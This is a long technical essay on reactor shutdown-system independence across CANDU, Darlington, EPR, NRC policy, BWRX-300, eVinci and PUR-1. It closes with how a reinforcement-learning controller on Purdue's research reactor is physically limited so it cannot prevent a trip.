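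In Bereznai's computerized design, fibre-optic links connect the second shutdown system's panel in the main control room, including its manual trip buttons, to that system's computers in the secondary control area. The links stop an electrical fault from spreading between the rooms. However, if the manual signal has to pass through the trip computers, a software fault could block both the button and the automatic trip. The operator would then need the first system, which provides the diversity that a button wired directly to the second system's valves would otherwise provide.

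Both shutdown systems can work without the regulating computers. The regulating system has its own hardware, software and measurement channels (A, B and C). Its motors wind the rods back up after a trip, but only once the trip signal has cleared and an operator has reset the system. The motor circuits are electrically separate from the clutch circuits, so running a motor cannot keep a rod from falling. An interlock also prevents the rods from being withdrawn while the second system is tripped or unavailable.

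A CANDU reactor's regulating system uses devices other than the shutdown rods for routine control, and the shutdown rods normally stay fully withdrawn. An autonomous controller therefore could not gradually use up their effect by moving them for some other purpose. This separation avoids one of the weaknesses at Chernobyl, where operators used many of the same rods to regulate power and to stop the reactor.

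A learned controller could still affect the trip by changing conditions in the reactor. The neutron detectors measure power at particular places in the core, and engineers choose their locations and setpoints for the power distributions that normal operation or a single device failure could produce. The controller might produce other distributions. The CNSC warns that some trip measurements could be "masked" or "blinded" by control system action and expects the designer to show that this cannot happen.

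*Safety Systems* explains that cables for the regulating system and the first shutdown system may share a route, because a plant lacks the room to separate everything. The second system's cables must run elsewhere. A large fire could therefore damage the regulating computers and the first system together, although this damage would probably make the rods fall. The second system's neutron detectors enter the core horizontally instead of vertically, and its ion chambers, which measure how fast power is rising, are on the opposite side of the reactor from the first system's.

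However, both systems use the same type of ion chamber for their fastest trip, as Mohindra, Vartolomei and McDonald point out in *Fission Chambers for CANDU® SDS Neutronic Trip Applications*. A design flaw in that instrument could affect both systems, even though one uses rods and the other gadolinium. The paper describes another kind of detector that could do the same job, so using it in one of the two systems would be a sensible way to reduce this risk.

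Both systems must also detect the same accidents. Thompson, Baudouin and colleagues report in *Modifications to the Shutdown Systems to Augment Reactor 27 Trip Coverage* that the original CANDU 600 design had no automatic trip on the second system for a loss of power to a single coolant pump. Engineers tested this event from full power at Point Lepreau in New Brunswick and then planned changes to the high-pressure trips on both systems. Without such changes, an operator would have had to trip the second system manually if the first had failed in this event.

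### Testing for one failure in a thousand

Each shutdown system has a target unavailability of less than 0.001, or about eight hours a year. Bereznai adds that the reactor may not run at power when either system is known to be unavailable. Most of the eight hours must therefore come from faults that nobody has noticed, and frequent tests limit how long those faults go undetected.

Suppose a part develops a hidden fault once every ten years. With weekly tests, the fault lasts three and a half days on average before someone finds it, which gives an unavailability of 3.5/3,650, or just under 0.001. With monthly tests, it would be about 0.004. Engineers can thus estimate a system's reliability from how often its parts fail and how often workers test them.

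Testing the whole second shutdown system directly would be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each real firing shuts the reactor down for 40 hours or more while xenon decays, so the trials would keep it shut down for nearly 14 years.

CANDU operators test the parts separately instead. They can trip one logic channel without tripping the reactor, because a reactor trip requires two. About once a week, they release each rod briefly and re-engage the clutch before the rod enters the core. This shows that the clutch releases and the rod starts to move, but not that the rod can fall all the way. For the second system, they open valves in combinations that do not inject the solution. Before a long planned shutdown, they can fire this system and inject the solution, which may reveal faults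 that the partial tests missed.

*Safety Systems* reports that the systems' unavailability in practice has been about one in 10,000, better than the target. Multiplying the target figures for the two systems would give a one-in-a-million chance that both fail on demand. As with the breakers at Salem, this assumes that the failures are independent. The shared ion chamber design, fires, maintenance mistakes and the possibility of an accident that neither system was designed to detect are all reasons to doubt that assumption. No practical number of tests could confirm such a small figure.

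The CNSC uses a more cautious target of less than one failure to shut down in 100,000 demands, and states that the two means may not be completely independent. If the first system just meets its own target, this overall target allows the second to fail in up to one of every 100 cases where the first has failed, which is ten times as often as simple multiplication allows.

### The Darlington software dispute

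Software made the independence of the two systems harder to judge. Gilbert's *The Application of Computers in 600MWe CANDU Shutdown Systems* describes how earlier CANDU 600 plants in Canada used small computers for some of their trip logic. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, the utility Ontario Hydro put all the trip decisions of both systems in software. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* gives the size of the programs as 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 of Pascal. According to *CANDU Safety* (2001), the programs were written in different languages and by different groups to guard against shared mistakes.

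The AECB had concerns by 1987, when the plant was nearing completion. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) recall in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* that the developers had tested the software thoroughly but had not written sufficiently detailed requirements. Tests can show whether a program meets its requirements, but they are much less useful if the requirements leave important cases open. The AECB also had no experience judging this kind of software, so it asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice.

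Following Parnas's method, Ontario Hydro and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the CANDU's designer, first wrote a precise mathematical description of what each shutdown system should do, mostly in tables. A table for a high-power trip might have three rows: trip if power is above the setpoint, clear the trip if power is below a lower reset level, and keep the previous state if power is in between. The rows must cover every possible reading without overlapping. An engineer can check such a table without reading the code.

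A team of analysts then worked backwards from the code, writing tables of what each part of the program actually did. Another team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference. Finally, the developers presented the results to the AECB in meetings led by an independent consultant. Parnas, Asmis and Madey argue in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that this kind of systematic comparison makes software acceptable for many safety-critical uses.

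The AECB was satisfied that the programs would work safely, and in 1990 it granted Darlington a conditional, time-limited licence. The licence barred changes to the shutdown software, because even a small one might have meant repeating most of the analysis. Ontario Hydro also had to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it. These terms let the plant start, but the delay had already been extremely expensive.

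In the redesign, engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start and checked the design against them before checking the code against the design. Lawford and Wassyng describe this verification for each of the two shutdown systems in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*. The developers used different procedures for much of the work on the two systems to preserve diversity. The regulator examined a part of the finished product in detail, and the developers could not predict which part it would choose. Wassyng and colleagues consider the approach largely successful, though they write partly as participants.

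The checks at Darlington made either program less likely to depart from its requirements. They offered less protection against a mistake in the requirements, which two teams could reproduce in two programming languages. Using different physical means of shutdown does not solve this problem either, since neither the rods nor the gadolinium will move unless something or someone triggers them.

Analysts spent a long time and a lot of money checking about 20,000 lines of fixed, readable code. Checking a learned controller in the same way would be even harder, but its developers can avoid this if the controller can affect only the regulating system.

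### Other second means of shutdown

Other reactors also have a second way to reduce reactivity, but it usually works more slowly than the CANDU injection system. The American criteria on reactivity control, for example, do not require a second fast trip.

| Second means | Speed | What starts it | Can it hold the core cold and shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadolinium in CANDU reactors | Takes effect in about a second | Automatic signal or operator | Yes, while it stays in the moderator |
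| Boron in pressurized-water reactors | Minutes to hours | Operators in normal shutdowns; automatic signal when emergency cooling injects borated water | Yes, usually together with the rods |
| Standby liquid control in boiling-water reactors | Tens of minutes | Automatic signal in some plants, operator in others | Yes, without the rods |
| Absorber balls in some gas-cooled reactors | Seconds after release | Automatic signal or operator, depending on the design | Usually, if enough balls enter the core |

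Boron acts slowly because it has to mix with the coolant and reach the core. The CNSC notes that designers of pressurized-water reactors often rely on borated water from the emergency cooling system to supplement the rods in the long term.

At the pumping rate and concentration in the American ATWS rule, standby liquid control delivers about 8 kilograms of boron a minute. A reactor containing 300 tonnes of water and needing 700 parts of boron per million to stay shut down when cold would need 210 kilograms, which would take about 25 minutes to inject. Power starts to fall earlier, but the system is too slow to replace a trip that has to work within seconds. If an operator has to start it, the time they take to decide adds to the delay.

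Absorber balls can fall quickly under gravity and may enter a channel too distorted for a rod. According to *Safety Systems*, early British gas-cooled reactors could blow boron dust into the core as a last resort. Nobody could have removed all the dust, so using it would have ended the reactor's working life. Later designs used balls that workers could remove.

An emergency system that wrecks the plant may be less safe than it looks, because operators will hesitate to use it and may even disable it for fear of a false trip. The CANDU injection system has a milder version of this problem, since triggering it stops electricity production for about two days. Automatic initiation reduces the effect of hesitation in fast accidents. For slower events in which the manual trip matters, operators need a clear rule for when to trigger the injection system and assurance that their employer will not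 penalize them for a cautious decision.

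## The EPR and later digital plants: a manual trip that does not depend on software

At Darlington, the regulator wanted proof that the trip software was correct. Two decades later, the regulators reviewing the EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor from the French company AREVA, also asked what would still work if the software failed and how far the control system could interfere with it. In ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), the British, French and Finnish regulators object that the safety and control systems in the original design were not independent, because there was "a very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between them.

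*UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), a letter that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sent to AREVA and the French utility EDF in April, gives the details of the links. The joint statement of 2 November does not list them.

### The links between control and protection

HSE puts control and safety equipment into three classes, with Class 1 the most important to safety. The EPR's protection system was Class 1 and ran on the Teleperm XS computer platform. Many of the other systems were Class 2 or 3 and ran on SPPA-T2000, a Siemens platform. One of these could trip the reactor if the protection system failed. The same company had originally developed both platforms, and they exchanged a lot of data.

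HSE had serious reservations about the direction of some of this traffic. In British practice, a safety system may send data to lower-class systems over a network but receives none from them. In the EPR, lower-class systems could send signals to the protection system, such as permissives, which switch a protective function on or off depending on the plant's state. A wrong permissive might therefore disable a trip even when the trip's own equipment was working.

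The main reactor controls also ran on Teleperm XS, the same platform as the protection system. A flaw in the platform could make the controller disturb the reactor and stop the protection system from responding, even if the two systems' cables were separated.

The manual trip had similar problems. Neither the main control room nor the remote shutdown station had any Class 1 manual controls. The panel of conventional switches was Class 2 and was connected to the protection system by a data bus. The manual trip command appeared to pass through a Class 3 computer system, so operators who no longer trusted the computers would still have depended on one. HSE pointed out that the AP1000 and Sizewell B, a British pressurized-water reactor, had a hardwired manual trip.

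### A claim of one failure in a billion

EDF and AREVA's risk analysis assumed that the protection system would fail once in 100,000 demands and the SPPA-T2000 backup once in 10,000. If the two were independent, both would fail together once in a billion demands. HSE thought the individual figures would be very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate. Nuclear standards normally limit the claim for a computer-based system to one failure in 10,000 demands, even in Class 1. The claim for the backup was at that limit, although as far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed the platform to the standards for nuclear protection systems.

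Sizewell B has a computerized protection system and a second one built from magnetic logic, which uses small magnetized cores instead of a processor. For the most frequent faults, its owners claimed that both systems would fail together once in ten million demands. That is a hundred times the failure rate that EDF and AREVA claimed for two computer systems.

Testing cannot confirm such small failure probabilities. Engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the protection system met its target, by the same calculation as for the CANDU injection system. The combined figure is even less certain, because it assumes that the backup fails only once in every 10,000 protection system failures. If one in a hundred protection system failures had a cause that also disabled the backup, both would fail about once in ten million demands.

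### What EDF and AREVA changed

AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. The joint statement indeed describes no sequence of failures leading to an accident. But the safety analysis relied on the backup working when the protection system failed, so weak independence undermined the analysis even without a known fault. AREVA and the future operators agreed to change the architecture. This was harder in Finland and France, where construction was already well advanced, and the regulators accepted that each country might need a different solution.

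Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the final British assessment, lists the main changes to the UK design:

- EDF and AREVA reduced the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems.
- They added a Class 2 backup without computers, the non-computerised safety system.
- Network links from the protection system to lower-class systems became one-way, outward only.
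- The control rooms gained Class 1 displays and manual controls.

A few inward signals remained, but they ran on individual wires instead of a network. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the UK design, states that a wrong signal on one of these wires would either not affect the most important safety functions or push them in the safe direction. Some wrong signals could still go unnoticed until the next periodic test.

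World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports that HSE closed the original complaint. The new backup still lacked a detailed design, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation raised as a formal issue in *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* (2011). By March 2013 the regulator was broadly satisfied and considered the control and protection design suitable for construction, subject to further detail at each site.

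### Why four identical channels can fail together

The four redundant channels of a digital protection system usually run the same software. An error in that software is present from the start but has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Because the channels all measure the same plant, that combination may trigger the error in all of them at almost the same moment. IAEA's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2018 report on current practice, notes that the shared error may be in the application program, the operating system or the tools used to develop them.

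Suppose that any two of four channels can trip the reactor, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at random on demand. The trip fails only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of about

4 × 0.001³ = 0.000000004

or four in a billion. Now suppose that there is also a one-in-100,000 chance that a software error disables all four. The probability of a failed trip rises to about one in 100,000, or 2,500 times as high. A fifth channel with the same software would make almost no difference.

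A computer has too many internal states for engineers to test them all, even when its task is simple. Relays, analogue circuits and magnetic logic can do much less, which makes them easier to check. They cannot do the more complex calculations that help a digital system trip at the right moment, so they suit a backup better than a main system. They can still suffer common-cause failures, and the IAEA recommends reviewing how relays have failed in service before relying on them.

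### Diverse backups in five designs

The table compares the diverse actuation systems in five reactor designs. These systems back up the main protection system and use different technology from it. The descriptions come from the IAEA and, for the UK EPR, from EDF and AREVA.

| Design | Automatic backup | Sensors | Manual trip that avoids the main protection software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 (EPR, Finland) | Analogue circuits and wired logic modules | Shared | Push buttons wired to the backup |
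| Flamanville 3 (EPR, France) | A second computer platform | Shared | Buttons wired to the trip breakers and contactors |
| UK EPR | A non-computerized system and a second computer platform | Shared | Through the non-computerized system to the trip breakers |
| US-APWR (Mitsubishi) | Analogue circuits, solid-state logic and relays | Shared | Switches on a separate panel |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | Programmable logic chips | Separate | Switches wired directly to the final equipment |

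Designers of the three EPRs answered the same complaint in different ways. At Flamanville 3, the two computer platforms back each other up, and the backup's setpoints lie beyond those of the protection system so that the protection system acts first. EDF added a small third system of five cabinets because it was unsure whether SPPA-T2000 would pass its nuclear qualification, and kept the cabinets after SPPA-T2000 passed. At Olkiluoto 3, engineers built the backup from simple modules wired together. The modules contain programmable logic that is fixed at the factory, so even a "hardwired" system may not be entirely free of programming.

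Separate sensors, as in the AP1000, keep one false reading from affecting both systems but add equipment to install and test. The better choice depends on which failure the designers want to guard against.

Whether a manual trip can replace an automatic backup depends mainly on how much time operators have to act. The IAEA found that some countries accept manual action if operators have at least 20 or 30 minutes, some accept it for other safety equipment but not for a reactor trip, and some set no restriction. In the US-APWR, the backup acts automatically when a response is needed within the first ten minutes.

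### From button to breaker in the UK EPR

In the UK EPR, the operator starts a manual trip at a panel of conventional switches and indicators. One command goes by wire to the computerized protection system. EDF and AREVA describe another path that uses no computer:

1. The operator presses the trip control, and the signal travels to an interface cabinet.
2. The cabinet requires confirmation from a separate release button, then sends the command to the non-computerised safety system.
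3. Electronic modules in that system process the command and send current to the trip breakers.
4. The breakers open and cut the power to the rod drives, and the rods fall into the core.

The release button makes an accidental trip less likely but gives the operator one more thing to do. Requiring current in the third step is also a compromise. Inside the backup, a lost signal counts as a demand for a trip, but the final output cannot open the breakers without power, so it is not fail-safe. The shunt coil at Salem had the same weakness. Each cabinet has two power supplies, one of them from batteries, to reduce this risk.

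The manual path also ends at the same main trip breakers as the automatic trip. The protection system can release the rods in other ways, through a set of contactors and the rod drive electronics, but the non-computerised system acts only on the breakers. If the protection software failed and the breakers stuck, this manual trip would fail too.

The AP1000 avoids that problem. Its main trip uses breakers with both undervoltage and shunt devices, according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. The diverse trip instead opens the field breakers of the motor-generator sets, which stops the generators from powering the rod drives. The manual switches connect directly to this equipment and bypass the logic of both the main system and the backup, so they should work even if the trip breakers stick, as the breakers did at Salem.

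Operators must also know when the computers have failed. The UK panel uses a regular signal from the SPPA-T2000 platform to show whether the platform is running. This should reveal a computer that has stopped, but one that is still running and producing wrong results might keep sending the signal, so operators also need independent readings from the plant.

### The American policy of 1993

The NRC faced the same problem when vendors began designing reactors with digital protection systems. Its staff proposed a policy in the paper SECY-93-087, and the commissioners approved a modified version in 1993. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (BTP 7-19, 2012), a guide for NRC reviewers, quotes the approved policy's four points.

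The first two points require an applicant to look for weaknesses to common-cause failure and analyse them for each event in the plant's accident analysis. For example, the analyst assumes that a feedwater pump stops while a software error disables the trip in every channel. The NRC considers this combination less likely than the accidents that plants must normally withstand, so it allows realistic assumptions about power, temperature and flow instead of the pessimistic ones used in an ordinary accident analysis.

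Analysts usually begin by dividing the equipment into blocks, following a 1994 method that the IAEA describes. They choose the boundaries so that a fault inside one block, including a software error, should not spread to another. They then compare the blocks' design, equipment, functions, signals and software, and the people who developed them. If two blocks are too similar, the analysts assume that both can fail together and check whether the rest of the plant can still keep damage and radioactive releases within limits.

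The method also covers failures in which the instrumentation causes a disturbance and the trip that should follow does not occur. This case matters most for an autonomous controller because, if the controller and the protection system share software, analysts cannot treat a bad rod movement and a failed trip as unrelated events.

Under the third point, if a software failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing that function or another that serves the same purpose. The diverse means can be of lower grade than the protection system if it is good enough for the job. It can also be a manual action.

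The fourth point requires displays and controls in the main control room that are independent of the protection computers and diverse from them. Operators must be able to use these controls to shut down the reactor and start the other critical safety functions. If the plant relies on the controls as its diverse backup, they must act downstream of everything the software failure could affect, in line with the 2010 version of Regulatory Guide 1.62. Analogue meters kept after a digital upgrade may not count as independent displays if the new computers supply their readings.

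### The argument over cost and complexity

Plant owners and suppliers have argued that this policy makes digital upgrades too expensive. A diverse backup needs its own design, licensing, testing and spare parts, and possibly its own sensors and cables. If an owner keeps ageing analogue equipment because of the cost, the plant misses the benefits of digital systems, such as continuous checks for faults.

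There is also a safety argument against too much diversity. The IAEA warns that additional systems can complicate a plant and its procedures, make human error more likely and cause more false actuations. It cites a 2015 study by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded mainly by utilities, which found that problems other than software were the main source of potential common-cause failures. Many arose because designers had misunderstood what the plant needed, and the two different programs at Darlington did not guard against that kind of mistake either.

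The operating record gives this argument only limited support. The IAEA found no direct link between digital safety systems and common-cause failures, but such failures are so rare that nobody has made a rigorous statistical comparison.

In BTP 7-19, the NRC replies that engineers generally cannot prove a digital system to be free of errors. It also treats mistakes in requirements as a reason for more diversity. HSE pointed out to EDF and AREVA that Olkiluoto 3 already had a hardware backup, which suggested that providing one in Britain was reasonably practicable. The NRC had tried to limit the cost by accepting lower-grade equipment and existing analogue controls, but owners wanted more flexibility.

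### The Commission's decision of 2023

In 2022 the NRC staff proposed a more flexible policy in SECY-22-0076, and the commissioners approved it with changes in May 2023. An applicant must still assess common-cause failure, but can now use realistic event-by-event analysis, a risk-informed approach, or both. A risk-informed approach considers both how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do.

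Diversity is no longer the only way to address a software failure that could disable a safety function. The applicant can also show that the failure would not contribute significantly to risk, or that other measures would reasonably prevent it or limit its effects. The evidence must be stronger where the risk is greater. The plant still needs a diverse backup if the failure would contribute significantly to risk and the other measures are inadequate.

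The commissioners kept the requirement for independent and diverse manual controls and displays in the main control room, but an applicant may propose a different approach if the plant's design offers comparable safety. The NRC revised BTP 7-19 in 2024 to implement the new policy.

The change should reduce unnecessary equipment where a software failure would do little harm. It is harder to apply where the result depends on a very small probability of software failure, because HSE's objection to the EPR figures still holds. A new kind of controller adds another uncertainty, because nobody yet knows how often it will make a trip necessary. In such a plant, a wired manual trip is a fairly cheap precaution against errors in the risk estimate.

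### The BWRX-300's defence lines

The BWRX-300 is a small boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls* reviews the preliminary design for a unit that the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build. The designers organize the plant into five defence lines:

| Defence line | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Good design and quality, to prevent failures |
| 2 | Normal control, and early trips that stop small disturbances from growing |
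| 3 | The primary protection system |
| 4 | A diverse protection system, and separate equipment for severe accidents |
| 5 | Emergency measures outside the plant |

The automatic power regulator is in the second line. The safety analysis assumes that the primary protection system can handle an expected disturbance or design-basis accident without help from the regulator or the diverse system. If a single failure causes the event, then either the second line or the diverse system, or both together, must also be able to handle it without the primary system.

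The primary protection system has three divisions and trips the reactor when two of them signal a trip. It sends data to the control network through one-way devices, so the network cannot send commands back. A trip cuts the power to two solenoid valves, which release the air that holds the trip valve shut, much as in older boiling-water reactors. A loss of power or data communication also trips the reactor.

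Operators can trip the reactor with hard switches in either control room, and the signal does not pass through any software. The applicant states that operators do not need to act during the first 72 hours of a design-basis accident. The switches are therefore most useful in events that the analysis does not cover, or when several systems fail together.

The control and protection systems share one reactor mode switch, which operators turn to match the state of the plant. The switch has separate contacts for each system. If the contacts indicate two positions at once or none, the primary protection system trips the reactor, the power regulator stops automatic operation, and the rod control system blocks rod movement.

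Independence is weaker between the diverse protection system and the normal controls. The design requires only electrical isolation between them and physical separation of their cables and cabinets. If the power regulator causes a disturbance and a software error disables the primary protection system, the diverse system has to act, so it should not share software with the regulator. Its one-way data link to the control network helps, but cannot protect against an error present in both the diverse system and the regulator.

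The staff's description comes mainly from the Tennessee Valley Authority's own application, and the review concerns whether the preliminary design is sufficient for a construction permit. The detailed equipment and software will need further review before the plant can operate.

### ALS v2 and the eVinci microreactor

Westinghouse's eVinci is a transportable microreactor that would produce up to 5 MW of electricity. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC has approved the reactor's instrumentation and control platform, the Advanced Logic System Version 2 (ALS v2). The NRC gave its approval in a safety evaluation of two topical reports, which a vendor can use in more than one licence application. Existing American reactors may also use the platform.

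Westinghouse describes ALS v2 as using hardware instead of software or a computer chip. The platform uses field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic connections engineers configure for a particular task. These chips do not run a program step by step like an ordinary processor, and simple functions may be easier to test completely. But engineers still use software tools to design the logic, and identical chips in redundant channels can contain the same mistake. The 2012 version of BTP 7-19 therefore treats logic from such tools as a possible source of common-cause failure, just like software.

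Westinghouse also says that the approval opens "a path to autonomous operation" for eVinci, and it aims for a control system that minimizes operator input even when the reactor adjusts its power to follow demand. The NRC approved only a platform on which engineers can build control and protection functions, not a controller that chooses eVinci's power level or reactivity changes without a person. Westinghouse would have to justify such a controller separately and show that the reactor can still shut down if the controller and the ALS v2 logic both fail.

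## PUR-1, 2026: a learning controller on a reactor with a separate safety system

While Westinghouse was still planning autonomous operation for eVinci, a machine-learning program adjusted the power of PUR-1, a working reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, an Idaho National Laboratory news release of 13 July 2026, describes the experiment. PUR-1 produces at most 10 kW of heat, about as much as four electric ovens. High-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia helped calculate how an auxiliary rod in the reactor should move, and researchers sent the commands from Idaho.

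The team began with a conventional digital control loop, a program that compares the measured power with the target and moves the rod to reduce the difference. It then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system held the reactor steady and reduced small fluctuations in power without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand. Idaho National Laboratory does not give the length of the run, the power level or the size of the fluctuations. The experiment therefore shows that a learned program can hold the reactor steady remotely, but not that it does so better than the conventional loop.

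PUR-1 already had some automatic control before the July experiment. Its console can start the reactor automatically and then hold its power near a target, according to Purdue University's application for the digital instruments, *Submission of License Amendment Request, PUR-1, Docket 50-182* (2017). The experiment added remote control and a learning controller. The laboratory's Chris Ritter said that the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say". Whether they do depends on how the testbed and the trip circuit are built.

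### Data go out one way, and commands return to a testbed

The remote controller had no connection through which it could move PUR-1's three control rods. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment. A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine, kept up to date with live measurements. PUR-1's twin has two physical parts, the reactor and a testbed called CERVEROS in the reactor pool, and each has its own industrial computer.

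The control loop runs as follows:

1. PUR-1's instruments measure its power and other quantities, and the plant computer sends the readings out through a data diode, a one-way link.
2. The twin estimates the state of the reactor, and a controller chooses a movement for the auxiliary rod.
3. The command goes to the testbed's computer, which drives a linear actuator.
4. The actuator moves the auxiliary rod, the neutron population changes slightly, and PUR-1's instruments measure the result.

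The auxiliary rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, mounted on an aluminium extension. It changes reactivity mainly by displacing some of the water that slows the neutrons. The controller can be a conventional loop, a reinforcement learning model or a predictive controller. A predictive controller calculates how the reactor will respond over a short period and chooses the best rod movement.

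The predictive controller works within limits on power, reactivity and the rate of power change. These limits are software, so a fault in the program could remove them. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads a related project at Purdue and the University of New Mexico, describes a more elaborate software limit. Rules first narrow the choice of actions, then a neural network forecasts the result of each remaining action, and a scoring system excludes any that would break a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. This filter can pass a dangerous action if the forecast is wrong. The one-way link and the small rod still limit the controller even then, because neither depends on a forecast.

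The twin's display also recommends actions to the operators, who can move the main rods, and the hardware does not limit what the display can show. An operator could trust a bad recommendation and move those rods accordingly, so the trip has to protect against that too.

### The magnet circuit and the two buttons

Two of PUR-1's three control rods, the shim-safety rods, hang from electromagnets. A trip cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core. The third, the regulating rod, makes fine adjustments and is fixed to its drive, so it does not fall.

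Purdue University describes a single magnet circuit that runs through relay contacts in the neutron instruments, the radiation monitors, the plant computer and the manual trip buttons, and then through a key switch. The contacts are in series, so opening any one trips the reactor. Unlike most power reactors, PUR-1 has no voting between channels. This makes sense for a teaching reactor, where a false trip does little more than interrupt a session.

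Three neutron channels trip the reactor when power exceeds 12 kW, which is 120% of its normal maximum. Two channels trip it if power is rising by more than 14% a second. The rods must be fully in within one second of the signal, and with the old instruments they usually took 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. Either rod can start the shutdown once it is a third of the way in.

At lower thresholds (110% power or a rise of 8% a second), the plant computer drives all the rods in with their motors. This is called a setback. It often makes a trip unnecessary, but it depends on the control system, so the safety analysis does not count on it.

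One manual trip button is on the console and another is in the hallway, where people can reach it as they leave. Both interrupt the magnet circuit directly and do nothing else. If the console button fails, the operator can turn the key switch. The trip command does not pass through the plant computer, the digital twin or any other software, which fits the AEC's 1973 advice.

The buttons also protect against a software flaw in the neutron instruments. These instruments are all digital and come from one manufacturer, and two of the three that trip on high power are the same model. A shared error could disable more than one automatic trip but would not affect the buttons. However, Purdue University estimates that an operator needs 5 to 10 seconds to interpret an important reading and act on it, which is too slow to stop a power rise that takes a second or two.

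### What the trip shares with the console

The application describes the protection and control systems as "nearly independent". Each neutron instrument sends its reading to the plant computer as an analogue current of 4 to 20 milliamperes, and the computer cannot send anything back along that wire. If the current falls outside that range, the computer treats it as the most dangerous reading and trips the reactor. The computer also has a contact in the magnet circuit, through which it can cause a trip but cannot prevent one.

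The two systems share instrument cabinets, and their wires run together. Each has its own backup power supply for most of its equipment. Stray current is a greater concern than power loss, which releases the rods. If damaged insulation let current from another wire reach the magnets, the rods could stay up even with every contact open. Purdue tags the magnet cables so that workers can recognize them, but this is weaker protection than running them along a separate route.

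The series circuit does not eliminate systematic failures that affect redundant parts at the same time, although Purdue University also claims that it does. The circuit makes it very likely that at least one contact will open, but every trip still depends on the same two magnets and the same two rods, which could fail together as the breakers at Salem did. Purdue addresses this by noting that one rod is enough, and by regularly inspecting the rods and testing how fast they fall.

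The shim-safety rods also adjust power in normal operation, as many of the rods at Chernobyl did, but the learned controller cannot move them because its commands go only to the testbed.

### The worst the main rods could do

To show that the trip does not depend on good control, Purdue University calculates what would happen if the control system instantly pulled every rod out of the core. The calculation starts at 18 kW, which is the trip setting plus 50% for instrument error. The licence limits PUR-1's excess reactivity, the amount available above criticality with the rods withdrawn, to 0.006. The application gives a period of one second at this limit, meaning that power grows by a factor of e each second. Power reaches 48.9 kW after one second, when the rods should be back in. If the trip is 0.6 seconds late, power reaches 89.2 kW, still too low for boiling to begin on the fuel plates.

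The one-second period is about right, but the calculation omits the sudden jump in prompt neutrons. Theos and colleagues calculate that β is 0.00753 for PUR-1. The step formula from the worked trip also applies to a positive reactivity below β:

n / n₀ = β / (β − ρ) = 0.00753 / 0.00153 ≈ 4.9

Power would therefore jump from 18 kW to nearly 90 kW in a few tenths of a second and then grow with a period of about one second. By the time the rods were in, it could be well above the figures in the application.

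This does not make PUR-1 unsafe, because its drives withdraw the rods slowly. They usually take about five minutes to raise the shim-safety rods two-thirds of the way, their speed is fixed, and both the wiring and the plant computer's program prevent more than one rod from rising at a time. Reactivity therefore rises slowly, and the reactor trips long before reactivity has increased by 0.006. The safety of the main rods thus depends on slow drives as well as on the trip. A designer who fitted faster drives for a more agile controller would have to redo the analysis.

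### How the auxiliary rod limits the controller

The auxiliary rod limits the learned controller much more tightly. Theos and colleagues measured the rod's effect by moving it in small steps while an operator kept the reactor critical with the other rods. They calculated the reactivity of each step from the change in the neutron count and published the results as a curve of reactivity against rod position. Moving the rod beyond 30 cm has little effect, and the measurements become less certain there.

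The total under this curve, the rod's worth, is the figure that matters for safety because it is the most reactivity the controller can add, whatever the rod's starting position and however badly the software behaves. Suppose the controller slowly uses its rod to reduce reactivity, and the operators withdraw a main rod to compensate. The controller can then reverse and add back all the reactivity it removed.

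The licence can limit that total. *Technical Specifications for the Purdue University Reactor, PUR-1* (Townsend, 2019) lists reactivity limits first among the reactor's operating conditions, which cover the worth of experiments as well as the excess reactivity. If the auxiliary rod counts as an experiment, Purdue may not install one worth more than the limit, which the analyst can then use as the worst case.

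The effect of a given worth follows from the equation that Theos and colleagues use for their curve:

ρ = l\* / T + Σ βᵢ / (1 + λᵢT)

Here T is the period, and the other symbols are those of the point-kinetics equations. The table applies this equation and the step formula to PUR-1's delayed-neutron data. The first three worths are illustrative, and the last is the reactor's total excess reactivity. Each row assumes that the reactivity enters all at once and that nothing counteracts it.

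| Reactivity added | Share of β | Immediate rise in power | Period afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 7% | 1.07 times | 135 seconds |
| 0.001 | 13% | 1.15 times | 55 seconds |
| 0.002 | 27% | 1.36 times | 18 seconds |
| 0.006 | 80% | 4.9 times | 0.9 seconds |

By the same equation, power needs a reactivity of about 0.0031 to rise steadily at 14% a second, the rate that triggers a trip. A rod worth less than this cannot keep power rising that fast. If the controller fully withdrew a rod worth 0.001 at full power, the reactor would rise to about 11.5 kW and then pass the separate 12 kW trip setting within a couple of seconds. The rods would fall while power was still far below the levels in the university's worst case, so the controller's worst action would cause only a needless trip.

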